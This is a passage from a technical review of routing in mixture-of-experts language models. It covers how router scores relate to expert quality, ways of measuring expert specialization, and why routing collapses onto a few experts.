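*Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Panda, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise that needs less computation. The method fills in each missing output with a running average of that expert's past outputs, and the paper reports clearly better training than with ordinary top-k routing, with little extra computation. Suppose that expert 3's average output is $(-0.5, 0.5)$. Its inner product with the loss gradient is -1, which gives the router evidence that expert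 3 would probably have helped. But the average is the same for every token, so this evidence is about the expert's usual output and not about how it would have handled this input. That may be enough to correct large routing errors, but it can't help with an expert that is useful because it responds unusually to a few tokens.

### What a router row accumulates

A score on a new token has to draw on what happened with earlier ones. Since $s_i = w_i \cdot h$, the gradient on the row $w_i$ is the gradient on the score multiplied by the hidden state. Every training step therefore adds some multiple of a hidden state to the row. Write $m_{i,t}$ for minus the gradient on expert $i$'s score at training token $t$, which is positive when more of expert $i$ would have helped. Under plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, and considering only the prediction loss, the score on a new hidden state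 $h$ is

$$s_i = w_i^{\text{start}} \cdot h + \eta \sum_{t} m_{i,t} \, (h_t \cdot h),$$

where the sum runs over the tokens that expert $i$ received.

In the example, $m$ was 0.49 for expert 2 on the token at $(1, 2)$. One update on that token, with a step size of 0.1, raises expert 2's score by 0.24 on a token at $(1.1, 1.9)$ and leaves it unchanged on one at $(2, -1)$.

Each past token affects the router's score for an expert according to its similarity to the new token and the benefit that using more of the expert would have brought. If similarity mostly determines the score, the router is mainly sorting tokens, but if benefit does, the router holds something like the record of merit that the arbiter view describes.

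Ahrac and colleagues start from the same gradient and notice that each row of $G_i$ and $P_i$, the two expert matrices applied directly to the hidden state, also changes by multiples of the hidden states that the expert processes. A router row and its expert's rows are therefore weighted sums of the same inputs, which they call geometric coupling. The weights differ and can have opposite signs, so the rows don't necessarily end up pointing the same way. They also acknowledge that AdamW, the usual optimizer, changes a gradient's direction by rescaling each entry separately.

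To test whether the coupling shows up in real models, researchers ran the titles of 1,000 English Wikipedia articles through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B, and compared each selected expert's score on the last token with the size of its response. In all three models, higher scores went with stronger responses, at both $G_i h$ and $P_i h$. Selected experts also responded more strongly than unselected ones at $P_i h$ in OLMoE (by 0.29 standard deviations) and DeepSeek (by 0.28), but in Qwen3 they did so only at $G_i h$ (the difference at $P_i h$ was -0.01).

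The link between an expert's router score and how strongly the expert responds forms early in training. In OLMoE it was already present at 5,000 steps, the first checkpoint measured, and it weakened after 20,000 steps but did not disappear. In a model that Ahrac and colleagues trained themselves, the link was stronger for experts that had received the token than for those that had not, and stronger than when they paired router rows with the wrong experts. So a score does indicate how strongly its own expert in particular responds, but a strong response can be wrong.

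Their next experiment comes closer to usefulness. In one OLMoE layer at a time, they removed from each selected expert's input the component along that expert's router row, while keeping the selection and the gate weights fixed. For comparison, they removed 32 other directions, all perpendicular to the router row and taken from the same expert's weights. In 15 of the 16 layers, removing the router's direction raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median comparison direction. In layer 13 it slightly lowered the loss. The absolute effects were mostly small, with an increase of more than 0.04 in only three layers. (The loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the next token, averaged over tokens.)

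Experts evidently use the part of the input that the router reads. It's less clear whether each expert depends specifically on its own router row. If hidden states have a large common component and all the rows partly point along it, removing any row's direction would do damage. Repeating the test with the rows of other experts in the same layer would distinguish between the two explanations.

### A router with no learned parameters

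If router rows mostly summarize past inputs, a plain summary should work nearly as well. Ahrac and colleagues tested this by replacing the router matrix with averages. Each expert $i$ keeps a running average $c_i$ of the hidden states it has received:

$$c_i \leftarrow 0.99 \, c_i + 0.01 \, \bar{h}_i,$$

where $\bar{h}_i$ is the mean over the latest small batch. A token goes to the experts whose averages point most nearly in its direction, after a small adjustment that favours underused experts. This is an online version of K-means, a standard method for sorting data into clusters. In terms of the sum above, it keeps the similarities and throws away the benefits, because a hidden state enters the average whether the expert did well on it or not.

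The models had about a billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. Each layer had 64 routed experts, six of which ran for each token. Overload is the fraction by which the busiest expert's load exceeds the average, so an overload of 0.037 means that expert received 3.7% more tokens than average.

| Router | Perplexity in training | Perplexity on web text (C4) | Worst overload |
|---|---|---|---|
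| Learned, with a balancing loss | 15.09 | 20.54 | 0.526 |
| Learned, balanced by adjusting scores | 15.01 | 20.40 | 0.084 |
| K-means | 15.40 | 21.01 | 0.037 |

A router that stores nothing about how well any expert performs comes within 2.6% of the best learned one and spreads the load more evenly. This strongly supports the sorting view, but the comparison doesn't include a frozen random router, and such routers also did nearly as well as learned ones in the smaller experiments by Fan and by Mohamud. The result shows that clustering is enough for most of the performance, but it doesn't establish that learned routers work by clustering.

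The remaining gap in loss disappeared on the most common tokens, but on the rarest tenth the K-means model's loss was 0.061 higher. The gap was also 2.7 times as large on tokens where the sixth and seventh experts had nearly equal scores as on tokens with a clear cutoff. Some of this is due to poor clustering, since an average represents typical inputs better than unusual ones. But if learned routers do hold information about merit, it would make a difference on these tokens.

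Ahrac and colleagues also argue that a balancing loss damages the router's information. The loss sends every router row a gradient along every token's hidden state, whichever experts ran, so all the rows accumulate a common component. The researchers measured how alike the rows became by cosine similarity, which is 1 for rows pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity at three depths was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the balancing loss and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 without it.

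Similar rows don't necessarily mean worse routing, though. The rows $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$ have a similarity of 0. Adding $(3, 3)$ to both gives $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$, which have a similarity of 0.96. For the token at $(1, 2)$, the scores go from 2 and 1 to 11 and 10, but the gate weights are still 0.73 and 0.27, because adding the same vector to every row changes every score by the same amount, which affects neither the softmax nor the ranking. The perplexities of 15.09 and 15.01 also suggest that little was lost. The run with the balancing loss had a second extra term, which penalizes large scores, so even that small difference may not come from balancing.

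### Proofs that a router can learn the match

Other work proves that gradient descent does match inputs to suitable experts in simplified models. The data in these proofs fall into hidden clusters, each with its own rule for producing the answer.

Chen and colleagues gave the first such result for deep learning in 2022. In their setting, no single expert can classify more than 87.5% of cases correctly, while a mixture reaches nearly 100%, and the router sends almost every input to an expert that does well on that input's cluster. At first the router's weights are zero and noise spreads the inputs evenly. During this stage each expert begins to specialise in the cluster that its random starting weights favour, and the router learns these differences only afterwards. In one test run with four clusters and eight experts, the router sent each cluster to a single expert and nothing to the other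 four experts.

In *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025) extend the idea from classification to predicting a number. They too find that the experts must first become partly competent. Once an expert has begun to learn a cluster's rule, the router's row for that expert turns towards the centre of the cluster, and the rows of unsuitable experts turn away. This fits the arbiter view, in which skill comes first and routing follows. However, the algorithm then resets the experts to random weights and trains them again on whatever the router sends. (Kawata and colleagues say that the reset helps but is not strictly necessary.) The reset erases the skill that the router originally detected, so the final experts are good at their clusters because the router sent them those clusters during retraining.

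Liao and Kyrillidis (2025), in *Guided by the Experts*, remove the separate stages and train router and experts together, again finding that the experts guide the router's learning. Candocia, Varma and Davenport (2026), in *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts*, also train both together and prove convergence on a likelihood like Jordan and Jacobs's. For $m$ clusters of equal size, they need on the order of $m \log m$ experts, because each expert's gate starts at a randomly drawn data point and every cluster needs at least one. Each expert then starts from a fit to the data around its gate, so its location is set before its skill, as in the sorting view. However, their experiments worked almost as well when the experts started at random.

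| Proof | Experts | Routing | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Small image networks | One expert, with noise | Clusters' signals perpendicular; all experts learn at the same speed |
| Kawata and colleagues | Two-layer networks | One expert, later all above a threshold | Bell-shaped clusters; four separate training phases |
| Liao and Kyrillidis | Non-linear | All experts blended | Data generated by a "teacher" model of known form |
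| Candocia and colleagues | Linear | All experts blended | Widely separated bell-shaped clusters; unlimited data |

None of these settings has a layer that selects several experts by a fixed top-k rule and blends their outputs, let alone dozens of such layers. The two views are also hard to tell apart when the inputs form clean clusters, because the best way to sort the inputs is also the best way to match them to experts.

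Router scores would fail to reflect what the experts can do where the router cannot mark out the region in which an expert excels. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) analyse routing in these terms in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, taking the experts as given at each step. A router with linear scores draws flat boundaries between experts. If one expert is best for hidden states close to some central point and another is best everywhere around it, no flat boundary separates the two regions, so a linear router will give the worse expert a higher score for some tokens however long it trains.

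### Comparing the router's choice with the alternatives

Yoon and colleagues tested directly whether scores reflect merit by running experts that the router had not selected, though only from among the 32 with the highest scores. At each token of a correct solution to a hard mathematics problem, they drew 32 alternative sets from those experts and ranked all 33 sets, including the router's own, by the probability each gave to the next token. "Easy" tokens below are those to which the alternatives gave an average probability above 90%, and "hard" tokens are those to which they gave an average of 50% or less. A set picked at random would rank in the top ten about 30% of the time.

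| Model, last layer | In top ten, easy tokens | In top ten, hard tokens | Probability on hard tokens, router's set | Same, best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.5% | 36.7% | 40.2% | 60.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 65.9% | 44.8% | 26.2% | 38.1% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 46.2% | 26.2% | 42.6% | 67.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 95.8% | 59.0% | 57.3% | 78.1% |

The good results on easy tokens mean little, because there nearly every set gives the right token a probability close to 100%. The verdict that the router gives no useful guidance on hard tokens fits Qwen3, whose choice was about as good as a typical alternative, and DeepSeek, which did slightly worse than chance. It overstates the case for gpt-oss and OLMoE, whose routers stayed clearly above it. (Chance is a rough baseline here, since the alternatives are noisy versions of the router's own ranking.)

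The test also doesn't cover the experts outside the top 32, which make up three quarters of the total in Qwen3. Chen and Yao's results suggest that the scores are useful there, because drawing experts in proportion to the router's probabilities was far less harmful in a newer Qwen model than drawing them uniformly. Router scores may be good for excluding unsuitable experts but poor for ranking the plausible ones.

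A linear router seems able to learn some of the missing information. Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001% of the model's parameters, to prefer the alternative sets that had given a lower loss. Qwen3 and gpt-oss then solved slightly more competition problems at most of the attempt limits tested. The effect on routing was modest. On the same solutions as before, Qwen3's set was in the top ten on 39.7% of hard tokens, up from 37.2%, while the average probability it gave to the right token fell from 37.5% to 35.0%. That fall is hard to interpret because retraining also changed which tokens counted as hard.

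A fuller test would include every expert in a layer. For each token, in one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a researcher could replace each of the eight selected experts in turn with each of the 120 others and record the loss for each of the 960 resulting sets. The researcher could then compare the router's ranking of the experts with their ranking by loss.

As with the bids, agreement alone would be ambiguous, because training makes experts better at the tokens they receive. The scores should therefore be compared with a second predictor of the loss, the token's similarity to the average of each expert's past inputs, which the K-means router uses. If the learned scores predict the loss better than this similarity does, the router has also learned something about how well the experts perform; otherwise, sorting accounts for everything it has learned. The difference should be easiest to find on rare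 and borderline tokens, which accounted for most of the K-means router's shortfall.

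## Whether the experts differ enough to need an arbiter

Experts start from different random weights and train on different tokens, so no two end up identical. But they may differ only slightly, or in ways that give an arbiter nothing to decide. Researchers call differences between experts "specialization", a word they use in several senses.

An expert can specialize by word or syntax, for example by mostly receiving commas or past-tense verbs. It can also specialize by subject (chemistry, tax law), by language, or by function, meaning it does one job, such as closing an open bracket, whatever the text is about. An expert that received every "the" would be perfectly specialized by word. But it would run about as often in chemistry texts as in tax law texts, so a study of subjects would find no specialization.

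### How researchers measure specialization

The simplest method is to count which tokens an expert receives. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, divide the share of an expert's tokens that come from some source by that source's share of all tokens. If computer code makes up 10% of a corpus but 30% of what an expert receives, the ratio is 3. An expert that is indifferent to the source has a ratio of 1. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, use a measure called routing purity. With $q_{i,d}$ for the fraction of expert $i$'s tokens that come from domain $d$,

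$$\text{purity} = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E} \max_d \, q_{i,d},$$

where $E$ is the number of experts. An expert whose tokens are 80% Thai and 20% Hindi contributes 0.8 to the average.

Another method lists the most-used experts for each of two subjects and compares the lists by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of eight that share seven experts have a similarity of 7/9, or 0.78. Two random lists of eight from a layer of 128 experts would share half an expert on average, for a similarity of about 0.03.

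Counts and lists only describe what an expert receives. To find out what it does, researchers block it and record how much worse the model gets. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), the model assigned "brain" a probability of 15.6% after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". Removing a single expert cut this to 3.9%, one of the largest effects in the study.

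DeepSeek's researchers used removal to compare whole designs. They blocked the top experts for each token and argued that a model whose performance drops more is less redundant, because its remaining experts can't replace the missing ones. The reasoning is sound for redundancy, but a model could have no spare experts without any of them having a recognizable speciality. Removal can also miss specialists, since blocking one of two experts with the same rare skill may do no harm. Removal and routing statistics don't always agree, either. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) reports that an audit by Engmann, Adriano and Giese found no routing statistic that predicted how much damage an expert's removal would do.

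### Experts with several unrelated specialities

Early evidence suggested that experts don't specialize by subject. According to Lasy and colleagues, the developers of Mixtral checked where each expert's tokens came from in the Pile, a text collection divided into sources such as scientific papers and computer code. The mix of sources varied little from expert to expert, and the developers concluded that routing followed syntax more than topic.

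Lasy and colleagues repeated the check on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 of the Pile's sources. A few experts clearly activated more often on code or scientific papers, but most ratios were close to 1.

A source like "scientific papers" is very broad, so they also looked for narrower specialities. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognizable thing, such as a bracket after a function name. For each expert, they found the 20 features that did most to get it selected, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

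Each expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 groups in one late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in one late layer of OLMoE-1B-7B. The features would form a single group if each expert had one coherent topic, and about 16.6 groups if they were a random assortment. One expert responded both to "C/C++ preprocessor directives" and to "spices and herbs". Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialization. They suggest that it works because topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering with each other.

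Requiring a single group is a strict standard, because an expert in medicine with features for drugs, anatomy and symptoms might span several of the 50 groups. The averages are also well below the random figure, so each expert's features are somewhat related by theme.

How much experts specialize by word depends on the model. Lasy and colleagues tried to predict from the current token alone whether the router would select an expert. They scored the predictions by F1, which is 1 for perfect predictions and falls with false alarms and misses. The score was 0.56 in a layer of OLMoE but 0.30 in a layer of gpt-oss-20b. Predictions from the autoencoder's features scored 0.74 and 0.73, respectively. These predictions needed many features at once, since keeping only one per token cut the gpt-oss-20b score to 0.19.

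Such experts could still differ enough to need an arbiter. The same expert may be the best choice for both herbs and preprocessor directives, even though the two don't form a single subject.

### Specialization by language

Language gives the clearest evidence that experts specialize. Falke and colleagues trained small models on equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. Each model had one mixture-of-experts layer with 32 experts, four of which ran for each token. The researchers compared learned routers with a hand-written rule that reserved four experts for each language.

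Applying the rule to every token gave the worst results. But many tokens, such as digits, punctuation and names, occur in every language. When the rule covered only the half of the tokens whose language a classifier could identify most confidently, and a learned router handled the rest, the model did better than with any fully learned router. So experts that specialize by language help, provided tokens without a clear language can go to any expert. How closely learned routers approached this arrangement depended heavily on how the researchers balanced the load.

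Eight languages in different scripts are among the easiest kinds of real text to separate. Salomone and colleagues tested a much larger model, Cohere's Command A+, which has 218 billion parameters and runs 8 of 128 experts per layer. For each of six abilities, they selected the 16 experts that the router used most disproportionately for that ability. They fixed these groups and their own predictions before blocking any experts. A group counted as a module if blocking it harmed its own ability more than blocking 16 random experts did, and harmed each related ability no more than a third as much as its own.

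| Experts removed | Rise in loss on own text | Threshold from random removals | Largest rise on related text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – |

Removing the Arabic group raised the model's perplexity on Arabic from 8.2 to 49. On the raw numbers, Spanish and mathematics also passed and code just missed, but only Arabic still passed after allowing for sampling error.

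The result for mathematics also depended on the measure. The mathematics experts looked fairly selective when Salomone and colleagues measured the loss on correct solutions. But when the model had to solve problems itself, removing those experts lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on a mathematics test and by 11 on a general test, although the tests had only 25 and 80 questions respectively. Removing the code experts clearly made the model worse at predicting code but didn't change its accuracy on 60 programming problems.

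Salomone and colleagues may have understated how specialized the experts are. They seem to have identified experts by number and blocked the same 16 numbers in every layer. But expert 30 in one layer has no particular connection to expert 30 in the next, so a group chosen this way would mix specialists with unrelated experts.

### The standing committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* that the same small group of experts receives most of the router's weight in every subject. They ran the MMLU questions through three models and sorted the test's 57 subjects into nine areas, such as physics, humanities, and business and law. In each layer, they recorded the router's weights at the last token of each question, averaged them by area, and listed the $k$ experts with the highest averages.

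They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity and measured how unequally the experts shared the weight by the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income. With $c_i$ for expert $i$'s average weight,

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |c_i - c_j|}{2E \sum_i c_i}.$$

It is 0 if all experts have equal weight and close to 1 if one of many experts has everything.

| | OLMoE-1B-7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
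|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts per layer, selected per token | 64, 8 | 64, 6 | 128, 8 |
| Jaccard similarity between areas, average | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Jaccard similarity between areas, lowest | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Gini coefficient, average | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Gini coefficient if the same $k$ experts always shared equally | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Layers where the committee has over half the weight | 0 of 16 | 10 of 26 | 5 of 48 |

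A similarity of 0.87 between lists of eight means two areas typically share seven or eight of their top experts, which is far above chance.

The Gini coefficients are less striking than they look. Suppose that the same $k$ experts run on every token with equal weights of $1/k$, and the others never run. Each of the $k(E-k)$ pairs of one active and one idle expert differs by $1/k$ and appears twice in the sum, so

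$$G = \frac{2k(E-k) \cdot \frac{1}{k}}{2E} = 1 - \frac{k}{E}.$$

This already gives 0.88 to 0.94 without any expert dominating the others that run, and the observed values are only slightly higher. They do show that the same experts were selected repeatedly, since varied selections would have evened out the averages, but the lists show that more directly.

Wang, Xu and colleagues use the name "standing committee" for experts that rank consistently near the top in nearly all nine areas. A committee has one to five members per layer. The paper's layer-by-layer results don't support its claim that the committees consistently capture the majority of the weight. OLMoE's committees never get more than 44%. The highest share in any layer is 70.5%, for a committee of four in a DeepSeek-V2-Lite layer that selects six experts. Four experts that were always selected would get 67% if all six selected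 experts had equal weights.

### How much of the overlap comes from the test

The format of the test could explain much of the overlap. At the last token of a multiple-choice question, the model is about to name one of the options, whatever the subject. If every prompt ends with the same cue, as prompts for this test usually do, the last token is also the same. Similar hidden states get similar router scores, so the router would select mostly the same experts there, even if different experts had processed the earlier parts of chemistry and law questions. In layer 3 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the same six experts filled the list in all nine areas.

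Wang, Xu and colleagues checked their result on general web text, but only in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They used 1,000 samples in ten languages, sorted into four groups by language instead of subject. They again found small committees, which received between 12% and 66% of the weight. This counts against the idea that the test's format creates the committees, because an expert had to rank highly in all four groups to qualify.

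The members were mostly different, though. Of the 14 layers with published results for both kinds of text, the web and test committees shared one member in eight and none in the other six. Random committees of the same sizes would share a member in only about one of them, so part of the core persists. But a committee whose membership changes this much with the kind of text is hardly independent of content. The check also gives no Jaccard similarities, so we can't tell how much of the 0.87 would remain without the shared format.

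In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the overlap between experts depends on what researchers compare. When Salomone and colleagues applied their method to it, the top experts for different languages had a similarity of 0.60, while the top experts for languages and for tasks had a similarity of only 0.19. Their method favours experts that the model uses more than usual for a given kind of text, so it leaves out experts that the model uses heavily for every kind. A model can therefore have both a common core and specialists, and each method will mostly find one or the other.

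Wang, Xu and colleagues describe such an arrangement. In their examples, words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly went to committee members, while technical terms were spread over many other experts. The experts in these examples specialize by word and perhaps by function, although the paper's title suggests otherwise.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also blocked the committees of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 19%, and the share of unanswered questions rose from 3% to between 33% and 38%. The share of wrong answers hardly changed. With the last layer's committee blocked, only about 5% of the answers given were correct, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the "wrong" answers were probably malformed too. The committee may have been needed mainly to produce an answer in the right form. The researchers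 acknowledge that they did not block random experts for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the damage was specific to the committee. In Command A+, by contrast, blocking up to 32 of the most widely shared experts lowered accuracy on a harder version of MMLU by only about 11 points.

### Models with imposed specialization

Some researchers have designed experts to specialize. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) made four copies of every layer of an existing language model and assigned each copy a role based on a network in the human brain: language, logic, social reasoning or knowledge of the world. The router sends each token to one copy per layer.

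Training had three stages:

1. The experts trained on 3,055 worked examples in which another language model had labelled every sentence with one of the four roles. Each expert received only the tokens with its own label.
2. With everything else frozen, the router trained on the same examples, without the labels.
3. The whole model trained on 939,000 ordinary examples, with no further instructions about roles.

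The experts largely kept their roles through the last stage, although it made up most of the training. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced performance on two sets of mathematics problems, and removing the language expert reduced it on every benchmark. On broader tests, some groups of questions depended on one expert and others on several.

Removing the social expert slightly improved the mathematics scores, so the router had evidently been sending it some tokens that another expert would have handled better. These experts differ enough for the choice to matter. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues copied entire layers, including attention. When they copied only the feed-forward part, as in an ordinary mixture of experts, clear specialization did not appear at some model sizes.

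In *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025) asked whether experts of different sizes would divide up tasks by themselves. Their models had three layers, each with a small recurrent network, a larger one and a connection that passed the input through unchanged. They trained the models on 82 simple tasks of the kind neuroscientists give animals, such as responding to one signal and ignoring another.

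Making some experts larger than others did not, by itself, lead models to use the larger ones for the same tasks. Cook and colleagues measured how much a model used its larger experts on each task, and compared 20 models that differed only in their random starting weights. The average correlation between models was 0.03, so which tasks used the larger experts was close to arbitrary.

They then added a cost for using large experts. With $w_j$ for an expert's gate weight and $s_j$ for its size, the cost of a task is $C = \sum_j w_j s_j^2$, summed over the layers and averaged over the task's duration. The loss for a task with prediction loss $L$ becomes

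$$L + \frac{\alpha\, C}{L + \epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the cost and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $L$ makes large experts cheap while the model is still bad at a task and expensive once it has learned it. The cost alone raised the correlation to 0.15, and dividing it by $L$ raised it to 0.71.

The unconstrained models also depended on experts with small gate weights. Blocking every expert with a gate weight below 2.5% cut accuracy from 98.2% to 16.4%. By DeepSeek's reasoning, such a sensitive model has little redundancy, yet the experts in these models didn't consistently specialise by task.

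To fix this, Cook and colleagues randomly switched off low-weight experts during training. An expert with a weight of 0 was off 80% of the time, one with a weight of 0.05 was off 40%, and one with a weight of 0.1 or more was always on. Blocking low-weight experts in these models reduced accuracy by only about 10 points, from about 86%. When the researchers removed the largest expert from every layer, the models could still do simple tasks but did much worse on hard ones. The same removal reduced the unconstrained models almost to chance on everything.

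These models are tiny, and the result may not carry over to language models. But it suggests that ordinary training is unlikely to produce separate, self-sufficient groups of experts, since it rewards only the combined output.

### Rival answers and parts of one answer

Experts can differ clearly without needing an arbiter. When a model continues the text "The bank was", one expert might raise the probability of adjectives in general, and another that of words to do with money. Both contributions help with "solvent", so the layer can add them, and the router allocates work without having a conflict to resolve. If one expert instead favoured "solvent" and another "muddy", their outputs would conflict. The sum would be a compromise between two readings of "bank", and the router would do better to pick one.

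The evidence so far suggests that experts each contribute part of an output. Li and colleagues' weak results with a single active expert make sense if a good output needs several contributions. A core that handles common words while other experts add technical vocabulary would also be a division of labour. Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners is different because its experts replace each other instead of adding their outputs together.

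To see what an expert proposes, researchers can measure its direct push towards a word $v$:

$$p_i(v) = g_i \, u_v \cdot E_i(h),$$

where $u_v$ is the list of numbers that the model multiplies with its final hidden state to score that word. (This leaves out a rescaling step and anything that later layers do with the output.) Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, used a measure of this kind on 30 experts in OLMoE. They wrote a description of each expert, and from it generated prompts in which the expert should run and promote a particular word. In most cases it was the top contributor to that word or among the top eight in its layer. Since OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, a place in the top eight may mean little more than that the router selected it. Still, the experts ran consistently on their own prompts and in only about 20% of cases on prompts for other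 experts, so the descriptions did capture real differences.

Opposite pushes don't prove rivalry, because one expert may be correcting another's excess, like the two experts whose outputs of 3 and -1 averaged to the right answer. A better test would shift weight between two experts, A and B, while keeping their total weight and all the other experts fixed:

$$o(\lambda) = (g_A + g_B)\big[\lambda E_A(h) + (1 - \lambda)E_B(h)\big].$$

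Here $\lambda = 1$ gives all the weight to A and $\lambda = 0$ gives it all to B. The loss on the next token might then follow one of these patterns (the numbers are invented):

| Relation between A and B | All B | Half each | All A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of one answer | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Duplicates | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rivals, on text about finance | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Rivals, on text about rivers | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

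On any single token, one expert can do best just because it happened to favour the word that came next. That may be why giving one expert all the weight so often looked best in *Beyond Routing*, whose search used the right answers. Researchers should therefore choose $\lambda$ on one set of similar contexts and measure the loss on another. They should also pair selected experts with ones that were narrowly rejected, since selection matters more than weighting.

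If blending two experts usually worked better than using either alone, a poor selection would mostly leave a useful contribution out of the sum. If one expert alone usually worked better, and which one depended on the kind of text, the experts in the layer would really conflict, and blending them would let the worse answer dilute the better one.

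## Why routing collapses onto a few experts

Developers nearly always train routers with some form of load balancing. Training a router without it shows how much the router limits a dominant expert by itself.

### How a small lead grows

An expert that the router chooses slightly more often gets more training, so it improves faster than the others. Its router scores then rise, and the router chooses it even more often. This lead can start by chance. Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Experts*, point out that random starting weights and random batches of data give the experts unequal gate weights before the first training step.

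Suppose two experts start as exact copies, each with an error of 4 on a typical token. The router's random starting weights send 52% of the tokens to expert 1. In each round, an expert's error falls by half its share of the tokens, so a share of 52% cuts the error by 26%. The gap between the two router scores then grows by the gap between the two errors, and a softmax turns the scores into new shares.

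| Round | Error of expert 1 | Error of expert 2 | Expert 1's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.00 | 4.00 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.96 | 3.04 | 54% |
| 2 | 2.16 | 2.34 | 58% |
| 3 | 1.53 | 1.85 | 66% |
| 4 | 1.02 | 1.54 | 76% |
| 5 | 0.63 | 1.36 | 87% |
| 6 | 0.36 | 1.27 | 94% |

If the rounds continue, expert 2's share shrinks so quickly that its error never falls below about 1.2. If expert 1 had started with 48%, expert 2 would have won by the same margin.

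Unlike the experts in a modern layer, each expert in the example has its own error. But two nearly identical experts in a modern layer behave much like those in the example if both fall short of the target in the same direction. The one that has moved further towards the target pulls the combined output towards it, so the gradient raises that expert's score.

### Early observations

Eigen, Ranzato and Sutskever (2013), in *Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts*, described this loop in a network that recognized handwritten digits using two layers of experts. With ordinary training, the experts that did best on the first few examples overpowered the rest. They prevented this by temporarily blocking any expert that had received too much weight so far, then lifted the rule for a second phase of training. After training, the first layer's experts divided the images by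 where the digit was, and the second layer's by which digit it was. Since this division survived without the rule, the loop may be most dangerous early on, before the experts have learned different things.

In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues called the imbalance "self-reinforcing" and measured its effect on a language model with 256 experts, four of which ran for each token. The model's perplexity was about 35.6 with any of several balancing terms and 39.8 without one. In the unbalanced model, the busiest expert received 17.8 times the average load, or roughly 28% of all tokens.

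A useful summary of such imbalance is the effective number of experts. With $p_i$ for expert $i$'s share of the total load, and CV for the standard deviation of the loads divided by their mean,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2} = \frac{N}{1 + \mathrm{CV}^2}.$$

This equals $N$ if all the experts are equally busy and 1 if a single expert does everything. The unbalanced model had a CV of 3.01, so it was using the equivalent of about 25 of its 256 experts. Its perplexity was 39.8, almost the same as the 39.7 of a balanced model with only 32 experts, so in this case collapse raised perplexity about as much as removing most of the experts.

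### Other things called collapse

Researchers also use the word "collapse" for at least three problems that can occur when the loads are perfectly equal.

Experts can become copies of each other even when the load is balanced. *Function Over Form* (2026) compared several training methods and found that the one with a nearly even load also produced the most similar experts. A method that pushed the experts apart made them the least similar but left the load badly skewed. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (Molodtsov, Miasnikov and Beznosikov, 2026) warns that whole groups of experts may learn the same functions if every token has to use the same number of experts from each group, because the groups then all train on similar text. *Routing in Gradient Space* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained models on several text-classification tasks at once and measured to what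 extent each expert's training signal came from a single task. Balancing losses evened out the load but hardly changed this measure.

Another problem concerns the hidden states. Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, noticed that the router sends a gradient back to the hidden state as well as to its own matrix:

$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\right|_{\text{via router}} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} \, w_i.$$

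The gradient that reaches the hidden state through the router is always a combination of the router's rows. In the earlier example, the gradients on the first two scores were 0.49 and -0.49, and the rows were $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. Gradient descent therefore pushes the hidden state in the direction $(0.49, -0.49)$, towards the row of expert 2. Chi and colleagues' model had 32 experts and hidden states with 768 dimensions, so these pushes could span at most 32 of those dimensions. They argued that hidden states would therefore cluster around the router's rows and become less expressive.

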